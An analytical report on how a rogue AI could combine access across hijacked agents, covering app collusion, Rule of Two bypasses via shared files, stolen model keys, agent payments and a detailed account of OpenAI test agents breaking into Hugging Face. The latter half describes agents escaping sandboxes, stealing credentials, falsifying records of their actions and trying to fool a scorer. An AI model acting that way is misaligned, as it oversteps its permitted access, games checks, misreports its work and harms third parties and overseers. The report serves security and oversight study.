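In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues examined what happens when an app with a permission performs a task for an app without it, a form of the confused deputy problem. They surveyed 872 apps, and 320 of them (37%) had permissions and also accepted messages from other apps, which put them at risk but didn't prove they had a flaw. The researchers then examined the phone's 16 preinstalled core apps and built working attacks on 15 flaws in five of them. The Settings app, for instance, would turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off at the request of any other app.

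By the formula, this attack has no gain from combination, because the Settings app could already turn Wi-Fi on and off. But the attack lets another app get the Settings app to do it. Similarly, a hijacked agent can benefit greatly from another agent's permissions even when the two together can do nothing that one of them couldn't already do alone.

Two colluding apps can steal data that neither could steal alone. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that can read the user's Gmail login details but has no internet access. It passes the details to a second app, which has internet access but cannot read them itself, and the second app sends them out.

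Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017) searched for such groups with a method similar to calculating R(G). They extracted each app's permissions and ways of communicating, then applied logical rules to find sets of apps that might be colluding, leaving only those sets to check with slower, more exact methods. On a much larger scale, Bosu, Liu and colleagues analysed how data could flow between 110,150 apps. They found thousands of pairs that could leak private information or give an app access to data it wasn't meant to have. Most of the apps came from Google's store and only about a tenth were known malware, so a dangerous pair need not involve a malicious developer.

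To make two apps collude, an attacker had to put suitable code in both and get them onto the same phone. Collusion is probably easier with agents, because a rogue AI doesn't have to write the agents it uses, and an agent can act on almost any message its model can interpret, whereas an app responds only to the messages its developers planned for.

Ji and colleagues extend the comparison to agents, but their definition of privilege escalation is broader than the usual one, which concerns access rights. They count any action beyond the minimum needed for what the user asked. All three agents in the supplier example would break this standard because no user asked for a new supplier, even though each agent stays within its permissions. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the system often can't determine in advance the minimum a request needs.

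### Attack graphs

Security teams make a similar calculation for office networks when they draw an attack graph, a map of the routes an intruder could take. They start with what they assume the intruder has, such as control of one laptop. They then add every step this makes possible and what the intruder would gain from it, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. Some steps require several things at once, such as a password and a connection to the right machine, and the intruder may have several ways to get the same thing.

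Software can build these graphs from a description of the network. MulVAL, which researchers at Princeton presented in 2005, applies logical rules to a list of machines, accounts and known flaws, much as Blasco's team did with apps.

An attack graph can also include the steps by which an intruder gains control of more agents. The formula for the gain leaves these steps out because it assumes that the rogue AI already controls all the hosts. A graph for the supplier example might begin with only the mail agent. It would show whether the mail agent can send messages to the coding and purchasing agents or write to files they read. If it can reach both, one malicious email could eventually lead to the payment.

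The rogue AI may fail to hijack the other two agents, because a model may refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt on either agent succeeds half the time and the attempts are independent. The rogue AI would hijack both on the first try 25% of the time, and about 77% of the time if it could try three times with each. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that refuses a request once may well refuse a similar one. Repeated attempts also give the owner more chances to notice.

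With agents, the hard part is probably describing the system. A network map can draw on lists of machines and accounts, but a map of agents also needs to show which agents read which files, whose messages each one acts on, and what the firm's software does when a confirmation arrives. In the supplier example, an owner who left out the confirmation email would get the wrong answer, even with a full list of the agents' permissions.

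### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Many owners won't draw an attack graph for their agents, but they can use a shorter check. In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection can make it send the private data out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't complete this theft alone.

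Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, extends the idea from stealing data to taking harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta advises that a person approve the agent's actions or that the firm have another reliable way to check them.

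Both rules cover dangerous combinations of grants. In this report's terms, the trifecta is a minimal unsafe set with three members. But an owner who applies either rule to one agent at a time can miss a combination spread across two agents.

Suppose an enquiries agent reads messages that strangers leave on a firm's website and writes summaries in a project file. It processes untrustworthy input and can change things, but it has no access to private data. A reporting agent reads the project file and the customer records, then emails reports to the firm's partners. It has access to private data and can communicate externally, and its owner trusts the project file because only the firm's own agents write in it. Each agent appears to have only two of the three properties.

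A stranger now leaves a message on the website with instructions for the reporting agent. The enquiries agent copies the instructions into its summary, and the reporting agent reads them and emails customer records to the stranger. Together, the two agents have all three properties.

The owner misapplied the rule. The project file contained a stranger's words, so the reporting agent was processing untrustworthy input and should have counted as having all three properties. But the owner can see this only by tracing where the file's contents came from.

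The private data can travel between agents too. Suppose one agent reads strangers' messages and customer records but can't send anything outside the firm, while another publishes whatever the first reports to it. A stranger who hijacks the first agent can make it put customer records in its report, and the second agent will publish them. This closely resembles the case of the two Android apps, where one could read the login details and the other could use the internet.

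Even a single agent can get around a per-session limit. In one session, with no access to private data, it might read a stranger's message and save a note in its memory. In a later session, with access to customer records and outgoing email but no new messages from strangers, it might read that note as its own. Each session appears to follow the rule, but the saved note connects them just as the project file connected the two agents.

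Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected to its treatment of agents that process untrustworthy input and can change things. He argued that such agents can cause harm even without access to private data. If the coding agent in the supplier example read bug reports from strangers, a stranger could use a report to make it add a false entry to the supplier list, even if the agent couldn't see anything confidential. The entry would do nothing by itself, but a hijacked mail agent could confirm it.

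## What do payment access, accounts and model keys add?

Payment access, accounts and model keys can give a rogue AI new resources that keep it running after the owner cleans the agents it hijacked. It can use money to rent a server, an account to create keys and further accounts, and a model key to run agents that the key's owner doesn't know about. By contrast, emailing a firm's customer records to a stranger does harm but doesn't help the AI keep running once it loses the hijacked agents.

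A rogue AI needs only a working model key and an ordinary rented server to run an agent away from its first hosts, though the model provider or the hosting company could still cut it off.

### What a stolen model key can buy

According to METR (2026), an attacker who stole one of its model keys used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had put a login page in front of the agents' control panel, but a bug silently switched it off, so anyone on the internet could use the panel for several days. The attacker got an agent to reveal the key and also set up lasting access to the server. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, and the key gave access only to public models.

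The attacker therefore had both of the things that an agent needs. METR doesn't say what the attacker did with the credits, but a rough calculation shows how many agents they could have run. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Suppose a model costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million tokens of output, and an agent reads 10 million tokens a day and writes 1 million. Its daily cost is

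10 × $4 + 1 × $20 = $60,

so $600,000 buys 10,000 agent-days. Spread over three weeks, that is about 476 agents running around the clock.

These prices are illustrative, and real ones vary a lot between models. The calculation also ignores caching and rate limits. Agents send much of the same text to the model at every step, and many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. If caching cut the input cost to a quarter, the agent would cost $30 a day and the credits would last twice as long. Rate limits cap how much one account can use at once, so 476 agents on a single key might spend much of their time waiting.

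METR took so long to notice the theft partly because it runs large experiments, so its staff were used to heavy usage and spurious rate-limit errors. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and at the time this kind of key could not be given a spending limit. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

A smaller customer would probably notice sooner, but the loss can still be large. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico whose key was allegedly stolen in February. Their bill, normally about $180 a month, reached about $82,000 in two days. That is more than $40,000 a day, compared with just under $29,000 a day in METR's case.

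Such losses are possible because many providers let customers use as much as they like and send a bill later. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, handled cases in which criminals began using exposed keys within minutes and ran up charges of nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. It recommends spending limits, which would also be the most direct check on a rogue AI. A limit of $100 a day on the key in the example would cover one agent at $60 a day, but not a second.

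The limit works only if the intruder can't change it. An ordinary model key may only let its holder use the model, but Unit 42 warns that a privileged developer account can create new keys, remove billing limits and switch off alerts. A rogue AI that hijacks an agent with such an account could give itself more model access than the agent had.

### Buying and selling model access

A rogue AI might also buy stolen access, or sell it to raise money. Biometric Update reports that Google found the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026, and the numbers of buyers and sellers both grew. SecurityBrief names Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among the accounts in demand. The rise in price suggests that a stolen model key is worth more than it was a year ago, though buyers may not pay the advertised price. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools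 Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group that collects and sells credentials for AI tools.

Even with account prices rising, resold access can be much cheaper than the official service. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions. One seller, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. It pooled the $100 credits that Amazon gives to new cloud accounts rather than relying on stolen keys. Its terms, quoted in ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, are 5% to 15% of the official price per token, payable in cryptocurrency. At that rate, the $60 agent would cost $3 to $9 a day.

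A reseller would also remove one of the checks on a rogue AI, because the provider would see only the reseller's accounts. If the provider closed one, the reseller could move its customers to another. Kirk notes that stolen access makes activity harder for investigators to trace.

Buying model access from criminal resellers would be risky for a rogue AI, though. Unit 42 warns that resellers may send requests to a weaker model than the customer paid for, and may search customers' sessions for sensitive data. If a reseller substituted a weaker model, a plan that relied on a strong one could fail without the rogue AI knowing why.

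### A model key as a remote control

In a laboratory test, the security company Darktrace used a stolen model key to control a coding agent remotely. The provider's service ran the model and also let agents keep notes between sessions. Darktrace left jobs in those notes, and the agent carried them out and wrote back the results.

Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes an agent that completed nine jobs on a simulated company network, where it found a working staff account and sent out a 1 GB file. After setup, all orders, results and stolen data passed through the provider's usual address, so the traffic resembled ordinary coding agent traffic.

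The test began with the attacker already in control of a developer's machine, where a standard API key was stored, so it doesn't show that a stolen key alone lets someone take over an agent. The provider also offers delegated-access credentials, which would not have given access to the notes. Darktrace tested only one platform, found no flaw in it, and had not seen criminals use the technique.

Darktrace's method shows that a rogue AI might be able to direct a host without running a server to send the orders. But the agent's thinking and its orders both depend on the same provider, so the attacker probably loses both if the provider or the owner cancels the key.

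### How agents pay

Money is more flexible than a model key because it can pay for servers and any commercial model. In the new-supplier example, the three hijacked agents could send a stranger up to $10,000 a day. That $10,000 would keep a $60-a-day agent running for more than five months, if the rogue AI could spend it before the firm or its bank recovered it.

How easily a hijacked agent can spend its owner's money depends on the payment scheme. Google's scheme, AP2, uses two signed permissions called mandates, one covering what the agent may buy and one covering the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to check the mandates, and a language model can't run the screen where the user gives approval.

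The user approves the final purchase if they are present, or signs limits in advance if they are not. Suppose the owner of an office agent lets it spend up to $50 on printer paper this week. The agent finds the paper and signs the purchase with its own key. The merchant checks the purchase against the owner's limits, and the firm that supplies the payment details checks the payment. A stranger who hijacked the agent could make it buy the wrong paper, but could not make it rent a server.

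A hijacker could do more with a vague mandate. The agent drafts the mandate before the user signs it, so a hijacked agent could ask for wider limits than the job needs, and the user might approve them without reading closely. The agent might also try to reuse a mandate. AP2 forbids this unless the first attempt was rejected, but a hijacked agent may ignore the rule, so merchants and payment firms need to catch the second attempt. The specification recommends making mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

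Card networks give an agent a token, a substitute card number that works only under certain conditions. The cardholder approves the agent, the token may limit how much the agent spends or where, and the bank can still decline a payment. A hijacked agent could spend whatever the token allows, but a copied token would be less useful to an attacker than a copied card number.

With the x402 payment protocol, a program pays from a cryptocurrency wallet using stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually a dollar. The program requests something from a server, receives a price, signs a payment and gets what it requested, often within a second. Anyone who controls the wallet's private key can authorise a payment, so a rogue AI that copied the key could spend the balance from anywhere.

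| Scheme | Who authorises the payment? | What caps it? | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user, either for each purchase or through limits signed in advance | The signed limits and the expiry date | It depends on the payment method; the mandates provide evidence |
| Card-network agent token | The cardholder, with the bank able to decline | The token's restrictions and the card's limit | Often, through a dispute |
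| x402 or another crypto payment | Whoever controls the wallet's key | The wallet's balance, and any limit in its software | Usually not, unless the seller agrees or the payment is in escrow |

None of these schemes sets a standard spending limit for agents. Under AP2 the owner sets the limits, and the safest wallet for an x402 agent holds very little money.

Reversing a payment is also a limited remedy. If a hijacked agent rents a server by card and the owner disputes the charge a month later, the owner may get the money back, but the rogue AI has already used the server for a month. The dispute does alert the hosting company, which can then close the account. A cryptocurrency purchase gives the company no such warning, though the issuer of a stablecoin can freeze funds at a particular address if it acts before they are transferred.

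It isn't always clear who should bear the loss. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* asks whether the user, the agent's operator, the model's developer or the merchant should be responsible for a purchase that a malicious prompt caused. It adds that card dispute rules assume purchases at human speed, with one clear order to examine. An agent may make thousands of payments an hour, some to other agents that then make payments of their own.

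### How much do agents spend?

So far, agents don't seem to spend much through x402. Visa counted 109.6 million payments from x402's launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026, worth about $15 million excluding fake trades and tests. That averages about 14 cents each, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. Monthly spending fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

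Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) gives a far higher figure for August, but that figure includes every payment that uses the same technical method. One service that moves money between blockchains accounted for 88% of the total. Payments that looked like software buying things from other software had a median of six tenths of a cent on Base, the busiest chain. Bitquery puts their total value on Base and Polygon at about $57,000, but it gives the same figure for one group of Polygon wallets alone, so the real total is probably higher, though still very small. The records also can't show whether an AI controlled any particular wallet.

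A rogue AI would struggle to support itself by selling services on these networks. The median seller on Base received $2.50 in August, enough to run the $60-a-day agent for one hour. Some sellers do find regular customers: about 1,300 had received at least ten payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still trading a month later. But selling services honestly looks like a slower way to pay for hundreds of agents than using someone else's model key.

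PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported AP2's launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The number of supporters doesn't show how many purchases agents make with AP2 or how large those purchases are.

Human approval may become a weaker check as these payments become more common. CryptoSlate reports that many wallets still require a person to approve what an agent proposes, and that the approval can cost more than the payment. Owners have a good reason to remove it for payments of a fraction of a cent. If they remove it without setting a daily limit, a hijacked agent could make many small unapproved payments.

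### Accounts in someone else's name

Some services won't sell to an anonymous buyer, even one with money. Banks and payment firms have to identify their customers, and a cloud company may ask for a card or a phone number. A rogue AI has no legal identity of its own, but it could pretend to be someone or use an account that a real person has already opened.

Criminals attempt the first approach in bulk. Kirk describes an AI video company whose free trial received more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from only 251 network addresses. Many of the attempts used disposable email addresses. The figure doesn't show how many accounts the criminals obtained. Kirk recommends passkeys, which are login credentials usually tied to a person's device, and had not seen them used in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns that Okta tracks. Okta sells identity software and may benefit from this advice,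 but it makes sense because a passkey is harder to produce in bulk than an email address.

A hijacked account avoids the identity check because its owner has already passed it. A rogue AI could use an agent that manages a firm's cloud account to start a new server in the firm's name and at its expense. It could then install agent software there and keep running after the firm cleaned the original agent. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that the intruder who entered a company's cloud with an exposed GitHub token did something similar, setting up powerful computing hardware and AI services there.

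The firm can still close an unfamiliar server in its own account if it notices the server, which should appear on the bill. A cloud company can also require fresh approval from a person before anyone adds expensive hardware. That approval is a stronger check than identifying the customer once, because the person who passed the original check may not know what the agent is doing now.

Access to an email account can give access to many other accounts. When someone forgets a password, many sites send a reset link to the email address on file. An agent that reads the mailbox can read the link too, so a rogue AI might use it to take over accounts the agent was never meant to use. The attackers at Meta's help desk instead changed the email address on file before asking for a reset. A second factor, such as a code on the owner's phone, can block these takeovers if the agent can't reach it. A texted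 code adds little if the agent also reads the owner's text messages.

A rogue AI may prefer an old account with years of normal payments, because services often give new customers lower limits and watch them more closely. The account's reputation can hide misuse for a while, much as METR's usual experiments hid the use of its stolen key. But a few complaints about spam or unpaid bills may lead the service to suspend the account.

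### Can models obtain these things on their own?

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's replication benchmark, tests some of these skills directly. Its tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Those 11 tests also cover obtaining model weights, copying a model to a new machine and keeping it running there, so 60% isn't the success rate for getting money or opening accounts.

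In a separate comparison from the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps without anyone noticing. If each of four steps independently succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed about 13% of the time.

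AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate of its own accord. The results were more than a year old by late November 2026, and newer models may well do better.

These tests measure how well a model can obtain resources for itself, but a rogue AI that has hijacked other agents already has some of those resources. The owner of a hijacked agent may already have passed the identity check, opened the cloud account and attached a card to it. Hijacking could therefore spare a rogue AI the steps that the 2025 models were best at. It would still have the harder job of staying on a new machine after the owner notices the charges.

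## What happened when OpenAI's agents pooled access in the Hugging Face intrusion?

The fullest known case of many agents combining their access is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents had not been hijacked, but the records show in unusual detail how one agent's discovery can extend what hundreds of others can do.

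There are three detailed accounts of the intrusion. Hugging Face published a forensic timeline on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on the 11th. OpenAI published a technical report in August on which systems its agents reached and how. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers how the agents reasoned and worked together. Its investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

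### Impossible tasks and a shared store

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% can't be done as intended.

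Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking work to measure the models' full ability.

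OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, which ran on Artifactory. They discovered they could leave messages for each other there. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 27 June OpenAI's security staff noticed agents using the store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it.

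OpenAI rebuilt the store, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had a new message board running the next day. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% had never been solved by any model.

### From the test machines to Hugging Face's code

On 8 July, agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet. METR later found that about 7% of the agents it studied had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The table shows where the agents' access came from at each stage.

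| Where | What the agents gained | Source of the access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test environments, from 8 July | The software store, then the internet | Granted by OpenAI, then a software flaw |
| A file storage service, 9 July | One user's account | Stolen: a login exposed in public |
| A customer's container at Modal, 9 July | Full control of the container | A weakness in the customer's application |
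| Hugging Face user accounts, 10 July | Permission to upload | Stolen: credentials exposed in public |
| Hugging Face's processing servers, 11 July | Production credentials, then control of servers | Software flaws |
| Hugging Face's internal clusters, 11–12 July | Administrator-level access | Borrowed from the servers, then stolen secrets |
| Hugging Face's code repositories, 12–13 July | Four private repositories | Stolen keys |
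| OpenAI's own systems, 13 and 19 July | Administrator control of the store and a cluster | Software flaws and a stolen signing key |

The agents kept files and further credentials in the storage account, which was at a company OpenAI doesn't name. They also took over a container (an isolated environment for running programs) on Modal, which rents out computing power. The container belonged to a Modal customer that was running a similar hacking benchmark, and the agents did not take over Modal's own platform. The container gave them a more flexible internet connection than the storage account did.

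On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face users in a public dataset. OpenAI counts 14 credentials and METR counts two. The credentials let agents upload datasets as if they were those users.

Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's processing servers disclose its production credentials. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. That afternoon, an agent used a second flaw to run commands on a server, and agents eventually ran code on 41 servers.

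These servers had their own permissions inside Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. The agents used those permissions to read stored secrets, including keys for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They then downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one of them, but the change never reached the live service. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports Hugging Face's statement that nobody had tampered with its public models, datasets or hosted apps.

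Agents were also attacking OpenAI. On 13 July they broke into the software store again and stole the key it used to sign login tokens, which let them make themselves administrators. On 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found signing-key material, and code for using it, in a part of the store that anyone could read, and used it to become administrators too. The same day, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the attacks on its own infrastructure did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face.

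The software's maker had not known about several of these flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that the release notes for a patched version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight.

### How one agent's find reached the others

The main message board held more than 70,000 items, including about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Agents posted questions, ideas, results, programs and stolen credentials.

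A stolen credential was the easiest thing to pass on because any agent could use it. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a Hugging Face production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset, without needing to break into anything.

Methods also spread between agents, though with less certain results. Agents in separate tests repeated the trick that had made a server disclose its credentials. Another GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied the method for running commands and used it on a different server, but the credentials it obtained there did not give it access to the cluster's secrets. Sharing results required even less skill. One agent built a tool that sent commands to the compromised servers and saved the answers in a public dataset. Another agent then read four of the result files without ever connecting to the servers.

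In one sequence, several agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart chained permissions, each contributing a step. One made the server disclose its credentials, others confirmed the method and posted a credential, and a later agent used that credential to recover keys to Hugging Face's cloud storage. That agent then reported on the board that the keys worked and named the store they opened.

The agents also organised themselves. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, it met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of notes so it could continue the work. METR calls this successor PHASEONE[big] because it removed part of the name at OpenAI's request. PHASEONE[big] issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often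 passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents directed most of the attack on Hugging Face, dividing it into "lanes" that newcomers could join.

Anyone who could write to the board could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action. Agents then started signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. An outsider who could write to the board could probably have given orders, particularly in the first days.

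### Why agents joined, and which ones declined

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's messages and files were about Hugging Face.

The three accounts differ on what the agents wanted at Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agent was trying to cheat and thought the site might hold the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI also describes agents looking for answers. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the test's scorer.

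Within hours of starting the board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped records of earlier tests on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so according to METR the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

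METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
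| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, and an agent might want an old record for either purpose. The third row is more relevant to rogue AI because two thirds of the agents showed an interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials, although nobody had given them that goal.

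Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only a few that held back. One agent saw another's uploads to Hugging Face, judged them malicious and decided not to take part. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and chose not to do either, but it kept using its stolen credentials.

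In one case, an agent found email credentials in the Modal container and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent, 38148c, vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. Agent 38148c had itself found the Hugging Face users' credentials and discovered the first flaw in the processing servers.

Refusals like these did little to slow the attack, because hundreds of other agents could continue it. No agent warned a person, either. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered doing so, but none tried. One saw exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task.

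Agents also put pressure on each other. To learn about the scorer, the agents on the board needed volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another told it that its score was already lost and that the results would save hundreds. The first agent eventually decided to go ahead, reasoning that fairness required it. This is some evidence that agents will act against their assigned goal when peers ask, though OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate and these agents had similar goals.

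### Sharing or combining?

OpenAI's agents started with similar tools and tasks and access to the same software store, so they had little to gain from pooling their initial access. The first gains had to come from finding new credentials or methods. Once an agent posted one, every agent that read the post could use it too.

The timing supports this reading. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR couldn't determine why they stopped. The attack slowed a great deal but continued without its main coordinators. Almost a day later, other agents downloaded Hugging Face's code using credentials that agents had collected earlier.

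But the download shows that combining access mattered once the agents had found different things. Hugging Face's network protections guarded the code repositories, so a key to the code was apparently not enough to get some of the data. The agents also took a key to the company's private network and used it to connect the Modal container, which could then reach the repositories from inside. The container, the network key and the code key came from two separate break-ins over three days, and together they gave the agents access that none of them would have given alone.

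Agents also differed usefully in how much of their budget remained. An agent with days left could direct long projects, while one that was about to finish had less to lose from a risky experiment. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-lived single agent probably couldn't have. However, its clearest examples come from the efforts to fool the scorer, and METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted.

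It is also uncertain how many agents the break-in needed. OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromises at Hugging Face to "an instance" of its research model. METR credits the first server flaw to one agent, 38148c, and the first commands on a server to another, JAN183411. OpenAI may have used "an instance" loosely. If one agent did carry out most of the chain, the other 700 may have added less than one would expect from so many agents.

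Unlike OpenAI's agents, agents that a rogue AI hijacked from many owners would start with different accounts, data and spending rights, so the rogue AI could gain more by combining them. But the agents would probably find it harder to cooperate. METR noticed that OpenAI's agents understood each other's very terse messages, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Hijacked agents would run on a mixture of models, have unrelated jobs and not already share a goal.

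### Cutting off the access

Hugging Face revoked the agents' access on 13 July, and Modal closed off the container. Many agents relied on the same few credentials, so they lost access at the same time. One agent got an error, assumed the service was overloaded, and decided to wait.

Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents they were. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the company's statement that an autonomous AI system had driven the intrusion "end to end". Revoking the keys had protected Hugging Face but hadn't stopped the agents, which ran on OpenAI's machines.

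OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July about activity on its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

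In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. Staff later removed the software store from the test environment. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

The clean-up in early July had been much less effective. OpenAI had wiped the messages and cancelled the credentials, but it kept using a research model that had trained while the earlier message board was running. OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded some agents for using improvised channels. This probably made a message board a more obvious idea to them, and deleting the board couldn't undo that.

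### How far to trust the accounts

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems but had to infer why. OpenAI could see far more, but it was reporting on its own failure. METR conducted the only outside investigation with access to the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI set the investigation's terms.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the attack on its own cloud on 19 July. The agreed questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed METR to print only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. The investigators couldn't question the research model.

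METR took no payment but accepted free model use worth about $400,000. It says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions. These terms gave OpenAI a lot of control over an inquiry into its own conduct. To OpenAI's credit, it invited the investigators back twice when they reported gaps, and gave them many more transcripts.

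Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR also couldn't rule out that the agents reading the transcripts had lied, since the same model had taken part in the attack. METR's counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because it could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them, but its account of the attacking agents' motives is less reliable.

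### A freak event or a warning?

OpenAI's report draws rather different lessons about the models' behaviour and about security. It attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents combined. On security, it calls the same incident a critical shift and treats similar attacks by criminals as a near-term threat.

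The second lesson has more support. An attack of this size may well have needed all three conditions, but none was very unusual. OpenAI's review found that agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more and more often during one of the research model's training runs. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

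A better reason for caution is that the research model ran without the instructions and checks that OpenAI gives its commercial agents, although METR understands that it wasn't a version trained never to refuse. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with those instructions, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and METR's investigation didn't cover them. They also tested agents that had an incentive to cheat on a task, whereas a hijacked agent may be following instructions written to get past those same safeguards.

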